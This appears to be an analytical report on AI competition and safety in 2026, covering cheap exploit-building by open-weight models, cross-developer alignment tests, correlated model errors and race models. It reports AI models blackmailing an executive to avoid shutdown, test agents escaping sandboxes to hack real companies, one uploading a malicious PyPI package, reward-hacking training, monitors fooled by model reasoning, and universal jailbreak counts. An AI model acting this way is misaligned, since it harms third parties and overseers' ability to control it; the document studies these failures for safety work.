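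An open-weight model can build an exploit cheaply. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but building the exploit used to be the step that required the rarest skills.

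Suppose users install a fix at random times, ten days after its release on average. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, about 5% of users are still exposed when it is ready, compared with about 97% if attackers need eight hours. In the eight-hour case, cutting the average installation time to one day would still leave 72% exposed. This is why the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, which protects them even before they have the fix.

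The patch gap also limits how useful the adaptation window could be. Every repair that a Glasswing partner published before August revealed to attackers another flaw in systems whose owners were slow to update. The repairs clearly helped owners who updated promptly but may have left the slowest worse off. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that the greatest danger in the following months would come from attackers exploiting known but unpatched flaws in widely used software.

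### "Black October" and the harm so far

In the second half of October 2026, software companies and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people in the industry began to call the month "Black October". The vulnerabilities included PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals, and investigators suspected that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert considers this weak evidence about AI because thefts from cryptocurrency companies had long been common.

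A wave of disclosures can occur without a rise in attacks, because people who disclose a flaw have usually found it in order to get it fixed. A programme that finds more than 10,000 flaws will lead to many disclosures even if no attacker does anything new. Lambert expects the number of disclosures to rise for a long time and then level off as people repair what AI can find. The timing of the wave fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights about eight weeks earlier. It also fits the spring's closed models, since maintainers often agree to keep a flaw secret for some months while they write the fix. OpenAI had also released the stronger GPT-6 Astra in September.

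Real attacks followed in the autumn. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in early December that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British target was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, reported that millions of claimants could not use many of the department's online services for at least five days and that the government had not announced who was responsible. Neither report links any attack to a particular model, open or closed.

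The lack of a proven link to open-weight models is weaker evidence than it may seem that these models are harmless. If an attacker uses a model on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, the company can find the conversations in its records and publish what happened, but an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on private machines leaves no such records. Even if open and closed models contributed equally to attacks, the published cases would mostly involve closed ones.

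National statistics don't yet help much either, because the NCSC's figures cover the year to 31 August 2026, which ended within days of GLM-5.3's open release. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reported that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks that year and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of which it counted as nationally significant. According to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI had not invented new kinds of attack. He was concerned that attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a scale nobody had imagined, and he warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents.

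Open-weight models have also helped defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, though a critic quoted by The Next Web considers that claim overstated. This one successful defence still shows that restricting open models would take a tool away from some defenders, including those outside the vetted programmes.

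### Would an open release in April have been tolerable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence of a great change. He expected more security incidents, but thought existing trends would speed up rather than suddenly break. He also thought events would soon refute the warnings of disaster.

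Lambert had three warnings in mind. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Anthropic wrote that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", with attackers able to find unknown flaws in nearly all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's prediction the most reasonable of the three, and notes that any chaos had so far been confined to companies that run large digital products.

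After Black October he still largely held to his argument, but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He also no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word, because he expected that the whole software industry would have to change how it works, at great cost and with a period of turbulence. He wrote that this may count as fine for someone who already expected trouble from AI, but that the word is too mild for anyone else. To show why harm takes more than a capable model, he described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users who simply visited it. A criminal would still have to set up such a site and get people to visit it.

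The autumn's events can't settle whether Lambert is right, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent nearly five months using stronger tools than the attackers had. An open release in April would have given both sides the same tool on the same day. If, by the end of August, defenders had fixed half of the flaws that a model of this kind can find in important software, an attacker in September would have found only half as many usable flaws as an attacker with the same model in April. If defenders had fixed only 5%, the calm in September would be good evidence for Lambert's view. Working out which case is closer to the truth would take a count of the repairs and an estimate of how many flaws remain, as well as the count of 10,000 discoveries.

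Five weeks is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool. They need hardware or a hosting company that does little to vet its customers, software to direct the model, and a way to make money from the access they gain. The November attacks came after Lambert's first article. If investigators trace some of them to open-weight models, his evidence will seem to have been gathered too early.

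However, the predictions of disaster have not come true in the form Wiblin gave them. By early December, criminals and hostile states had been able to download GLM-5.3 for three months. Public services had suffered serious attacks, but software in general still worked, and organisations could still repair flaws and restore their systems. The experience so far suggests that the release was harmful but survivable after a head start. It is much weaker evidence about a release without a head start, or about a stronger model.

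### The December test

A much stronger model was already on sale. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building with help from the US security company SpecterOps and the NCSC. Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones because it has stronger protections and its designers left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times and GPT-6 Astra 11 times, after losing one run to an unrelated technical fault (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

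AISI told the models to take administrative control of the systems in the company's research division and gave them no hints. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected systems worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

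The test was easier than AISI had intended because a mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. They still had no passwords, but they did not have to break in from outside. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' own defences because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that OpenAI sold the model with stricter protections and required extra checks for wider access.

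Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. All 12 were on the same network, so they don't show how often the model would succeed against others. The NCSC said the results should not be taken as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But it also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

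Irregular had separately tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, which avoids some of the problems of a simulation. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. The improvement is large, but smaller than on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. When a test has a single goal, a moderate gain in ability can turn consistent failure into consistent success.

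AISI has said that open-weight models may have comparable hacking abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, the lag AISI measured earlier in 2026, an equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April. An equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would appear between March and June. But AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight developers would repeat the largest jumps at the frontier.

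## Does arriving together help safety research?

When several developers have models of similar ability, safety researchers can compare them. A researcher who finds a fault in one model can check whether the others have it and, if some don't, ask what their developers did differently. While OpenAI was alone with GPT-4 in 2023, nobody had a second model of the same level to compare it with. Several teams can also try different solutions to the same problem. And if one of the developers publishes its weights, people outside the companies can study the internal workings of a strong model.

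How much researchers gain from having a second model to study depends on how alike the two models are. If they share most of their faults, a repair that works for one will probably work for the other, but testing the second model adds little evidence. A result that holds for both is more convincing when the models differ, though a repair is then less likely to work for both.

### Tests across developers

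In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Starting from 250 written scenarios, an AI auditor based on Claude played the users in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model scored the behaviour, in nearly all cases with the tested model's identity hidden.

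GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. o3 was generally at least as cautious as Anthropic's best models, although it refused inappropriately in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 had some problem with *sycophancy*, which means flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore both produced sycophantic models, but o3's results suggest that a developer can largely avoid the problem.

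The ranking depended on the test. A second AI auditor, which chose its own lines of questioning and examined each model 50 times, found o3 no harder to misuse than the Claude 4 models. Anthropic had also built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the simulated tools in about 6% of conversations. Bowman and colleagues therefore put little weight on exact comparisons. They say the exchange revealed limitations in Anthropic's models and ways to improve its tests.

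In another 2025 test, Anthropic checked whether other companies' models shared known problems with Claude. It put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and others into invented workplaces where a harmful act would help the model reach its goal. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, according to its summary, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints.

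That result is good evidence that the behaviour was not peculiar to one company's training. It is weaker evidence of how often models would behave this way in other situations, because all 16 were tested on scenarios by the same designers, who deliberately left few harmless options. When Bowman and colleagues adapted the scenario to run on o3 and o4-mini, the rates were 9% and 1%. They recommend treating these tests as proof that the behaviour can occur, not as measurements of how misaligned each model is.

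A 2026 comparison found a fault in some leading models but not in others. FAR.AI tested the safeguards of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models against harmful requests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives and hacking. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented tricks into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance, and tried them on each model. FAR.AI counted an attack as a *universal jailbreak* if the attack worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

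| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The two zeros show that xAI and Google were exposed to attacks that two competitors could already stop. They don't mean that the competitors' models are secure, since FAR.AI used only known techniques and describes its standard as a minimum. If FAR.AI had tested only Grok, it could not have told whether Grok's weakness was unavoidable or the result of carelessness. But the comparison helps the public only if xAI and Google act on it, because malicious users can try another model when one refuses them.

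### Open weights and a parallel discovery

Bowman and colleagues could study only what OpenAI's models did, not their hidden reasoning. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its internal activity, change parts of the model and rerun it as often as they like. They don't need the developer's permission, and other researchers can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model.

Sparse autoencoders are an example both of what outsiders can do with this access and of parallel discovery within safety research. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a language model's internal activity hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite this activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features correspond to something people can recognise, such as text in Arabic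 script.

In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues published results from applying the method to small models in the Pythia family, whose weights are open. About three weeks later, Anthropic published similar results from a one-layer model it had trained itself, extracting more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. Because the method had worked for two teams on quite different models, other groups had better reason to try it than either paper alone would have given.

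The two teams worked separately but built on the same earlier research. Anthropic had published a study in 2022 of why individual neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and an interim report that December by Lee Sharkey (later one of Cunningham's co-authors) and two others had described the use of sparse autoencoders. OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied the method to larger models in 2024. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers reported that simpler techniques were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and they made the method a lower priority. The two teams' nearly simultaneous results had quickly confirmed that the method found interpretable features, but had also drawn several strong teams to one approach before anyone knew how useful those features would be.

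The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so when a fault first appears in a new closed model, outside researchers usually can't examine it until a comparable open model exists. Publishing weights also helps people who want to misuse the models.

### How independent are the models?

A *correlated failure* is a fault that appears in several systems because they share data, methods or tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. Counting all agreement would have been misleading, because two good models agree whenever both are right.

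Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did models with the same basic architecture, which the researchers could measure only in the larger set because its models were open. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

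Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the official answer is wrong, several good models will give the same right answer and all be marked wrong. The more accurate the models are, the larger the share of their recorded errors that come from such mistakes. The tests also used exam questions, and models that make the same mistakes on an exam don't necessarily have the same safety faults.

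The average of several correlated results is less reliable than the average of the same number of independent ones. Suppose researchers try a new safety technique on n models. Each result has variance σ², and every pair of results has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² / n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent results, it would be σ² / n. The n correlated results are therefore worth only

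n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the *effective number* of observations. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

As the number of models grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.6. A hundred models with that correlation therefore provide less evidence than two independent ones, and five results with a correlation of 0.2 provide more evidence than any number with a correlation of 0.6. Researchers therefore learn more by finding a model or a test that differs from the others than by adding similar ones.

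The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured is not a value of ρ, because it excludes every question that at least one model got right. The right value of ρ also depends on the fault. In FAR.AI's tests, two models had hundreds of weaknesses that the other two lacked. In Bowman and colleagues' tests, nearly all the models were sycophantic.

Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one AI model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It especially overrated models from its own company. In another experiment, 20 simulated employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Similarly,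 if a company used 20 AI models to look for signs of sabotage, all 20 could miss some of the same cases.

### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, during internal hacking tests, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and got into Hugging Face's systems. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests.

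The same problem at four companies is weaker evidence about frontier models in general than it looks, because the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all came from test environments built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, also lists OpenAI among the affected clients, separately from what happened at Hugging Face. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the disclosures that followed Anthropic's all concern the same underlying issue and "are not materially separate incidents".

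Irregular had invented a company for the models to attack and had not noticed that its name matched a real internet domain. The models also had internet access, which they should not have had. In most runs they attacked the simulated company, but in a few they attacked the real one. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed a password in one run and found login details in public repositories in two others. Irregular says that the real domain lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could easily break into it, so the incident showed nothing notable about any one model's abilities.

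Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes several different scenarios, so the false name can't explain everything. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure. The scenarios shared the same evaluator, an open internet connection and instructions that did not tell the model where it must stop.

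Two other cases are more independent. OpenAI's models had to exploit an unknown software flaw to get out, whereas Irregular had left a way out by mistake. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the tests where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The evidence that models may do harm in order to finish a hacking exercise therefore comes from three separately built environments, although more than three companies have reported incidents.

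The models may also have learned similar habits in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's production models did not go as far in the same simulations. If other developers also train on tasks that reward cheating, their models could have the same tendency even if no developer copied another. But the experiment involved one company's models in simulated settings, so it doesn't establish what caused OpenAI's incident.

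### What one disclosure led others to find

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and the search uncovered a fault that affected several competitors:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review 141,006 test runs and stops its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
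| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and the affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular informs the other AI companies affected |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings and urges other developers to check their tests |
| First week of August | Meta confirms an incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms three |

The best evidence from 2026 that close arrival can help with safety is that a rival with similar models, running similar tests, gave Anthropic a reason to look for past incidents. The earliest case in Anthropic's July review dated from April, and nobody had noticed it. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

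Rare faults are also easier to find when several companies run the same kind of test. Irregular says the incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the chance were exactly one in 10,000 and the runs were independent, a company with 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of recording at least one incident. Four such companies would have an 86% chance between them. The other three benefit only if the company that finds the incident tells them.

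Anthropic disclosed the incidents six days after identifying them. Google took about seven weeks to disclose its case after Irregular told the companies (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*), and confirmed it only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Google said it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI took a week to detect the attack on Hugging Face and was slow to disclose it, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*.

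But a fast disclosure can be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, partly because Claude had written in its reasoning that the systems were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous, and the researchers concluded that it had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. They also found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

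Google says that Gemini's behaviour was not misalignment, because the model stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the companies were real. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped by itself, but when researchers reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs. Gemini's three stops could likewise be partly luck, and Google could check by rerunning it in the same way.

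Other companies changed their practices as a result. Google and Irregular revised their testing procedures. Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep those models off the internet by default, state which targets are allowed and monitor each run as it happens. It also tells evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because the description turned out to be false. Evaluators with several clients may also apply these practices when testing other companies' models.

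Anthropic also used details that OpenAI had published to build new tests. In a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Adding more monitors of this kind might not fix the problem, since monitors that read the same misleading text may all make the same error, even if different companies built them.

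### The costs of many similar models

When several companies prepare releases at once, the same few evaluators have to test all their models. Irregular, one such evaluator, says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. When designing one scenario, it checked the invented company's name but missed that it matched a real domain. Shared evaluators make results easier to compare, but a mistake in one environment can affect all their clients. Adding evaluators with separately built tests would make it less likely that the same mistake affects many developers, but would duplicate more work.

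Some duplication is useful for the same reason. If Anthropic and OpenAI each write tests for sabotage, one company may catch what the other misses. Four companies gain much less by separately investigating the same wrongly connected test environment. Bowman and colleagues say direct coordination between developers takes substantial organisation, and they expect it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They think publishing the test materials would reach more researchers for less effort. But developers may then train on those materials, deliberately or not, which would make the tests less informative.

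Frequent releases also make test scores out of date, though the testing methods stay useful for longer. OpenAI launched GPT-5 after the joint tests but before the results were published on 27 August 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4.1 by then. The findings still mattered because the older models were in use, but a customer choosing a new model in September could learn little from them.

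Companies also have reasons to keep findings private. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is worth money, and publishing a fault can help attackers or put off customers. Bowman and colleagues write that much of the research on testing models for misalignment takes place inside companies that publish it late or not at all. A company that publishes is most at risk of losing its lead when a competitor is close behind, which is also when the finding would be most useful to the competitor's safety team.

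An evaluator with several clients may be the first to see that they share a fault, but it can't speak freely about them. Martin reported that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether other clients had the same problem. Irregular later said it had already informed all the affected companies in late July. Those companies could therefore protect themselves, but developers and researchers who did not work with Irregular did not learn until September that Google's models had also been affected.

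Outside reviewers also depend on the company for access. OpenAI commissioned METR and the non-profit Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The outside review did not cover that earlier period. Anthropic's agreement with METR to review Anthropic's own incidents gives METR access, for an initial eight weeks, to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents happened.

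### What the Frontier Model Forum and government institutes do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about attempts to distil their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. All three lose money when someone copies their models, so they have a reason to cooperate. But a company that reports a dangerous fault in its own model bears the embarrassment alone, while its rivals share the benefit.

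The July incidents were a natural test of the Forum, but neither Anthropic's account nor Irregular's mentions the Forum. Anthropic learned of the risk from OpenAI's public statement, and the other companies heard about it from Irregular. Members may also have talked privately.

Government institutes can compare models better than developers can, because they test several developers' models on the same tasks and don't sell any themselves. The US and British institutes have also tested Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that their work "materially improved the security of our systems". But Anthropic is praising its own partners, and its statement doesn't show whether other developers made the same repairs. AISI, the British institute, also published the unauthorised actions it had seen Mythos 5 take, rather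 than leaving Anthropic to disclose them.

The companies promised closer cooperation after the summer's incidents, amid several pauses in training and testing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, supported common standards for reporting such incidents. The three companies also planned a standards body without government oversight, which was expected to start by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could set a deadline for publishing shared faults, as security researchers commonly do for software flaws, so that an evaluator like Irregular would not have to wait for its slowest client before publishing.

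## Does a close race cut into safety work?

A developer with rivals close behind has less time to test its models and may shift resources from safety to speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this worry to a race for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Such a race would probably leave less time and fewer resources for research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The paper's premise is that developers can build a powerful AI faster and more easily if they disregard safety. Several researchers have used mathematical models to work out the consequences of that premise.

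### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

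A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, that the leader is ahead by d, and that the leader has chosen safety s. If the rival accepts defeat, the expected value of the outcome to the rival is

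(1 − e)·s

To win instead, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below s − d. Its chance of success then equals its safety level, so the expected value is almost

s − d

The rival accepts defeat if (1 − e)·s is at least s − d, which simplifies to

s ≤ d / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, or full safety if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without showing the intermediate steps.

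If e, which measures how much the rival minds losing, is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and therefore an 80% chance of disaster. The rival's expected payoff is 0.1 whether it yields or overtakes, so it has no reason to cut its safety further. A lead of 0.5 gives full safety. If the rival minded losing twice as much (e = 1), the same lead would give a safety level of only 0.5.

The lead d is the leader's head start divided by the time full precautions would take, so the same number of months can count as a large lead or a small one. If full precautions would take eight months and the leader is two months ahead, d is 0.25, and with e = 0.5 the leader takes half of the precautions. If full precautions would take only one month, a two-month lead is more than enough time for all of them.

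### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 |
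|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When everyone's capability is public, this is because the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink as teams are added, from an average of µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The risk falls because only teams with low capability cut corners, and such a team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

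The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* says that danger rises as teams know more, but in the table, when e is 0.5 and µ is 1, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also finds that public information is usually less risky than private information. In its model, states racing to use a dangerous military technology compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they learn that they are close. Epoch AI's scores for early 2026 would be news of a close race, since four companies were too close to rank.

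Taken literally, the two-team formula predicts almost no safety when d is close to zero. In 2026, however, FAR.AI found strong safeguards on two leading models and weak ones on two others, even though all four developers faced much the same competition. The formula is more useful for showing which conditions make a close race dangerous than for predicting how a particular company will behave.

### Is there only one winner?

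Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the first AI counts. In practice, developers that lose the lead have usually kept selling AI. Coming second has considerable value in science too. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, compared biologists who won and lost races to publish the same discovery. They found that the losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners got more attention.

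A lower e can represent a shared prize. If second place is worth 80% as much as first, e is 0.2, and a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.2. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. A company that expects AI to speed up its own research might believe it is in such a race, even if the market still rewards second place.

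Some authors question whether a race is worth the risks even if winning it would be decisive. Supporters of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes that racing is each side's better choice. It argues that racing increases several risks to the racer itself, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If this is right, slowing down can be in a developer's own interest even without an agreement, though a developer that wrongly believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will still race.

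### Does safety always slow a developer down?

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new security controls would add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If the increase applied to all of a developer's training, and developers were quadrupling their compute every year, the developer would fall behind by ln 1.2 / ln 4 years, or about seven weeks, which is as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index. The real delay should be shorter, because the 20% covers only parts of training and a developer can buy more chips.

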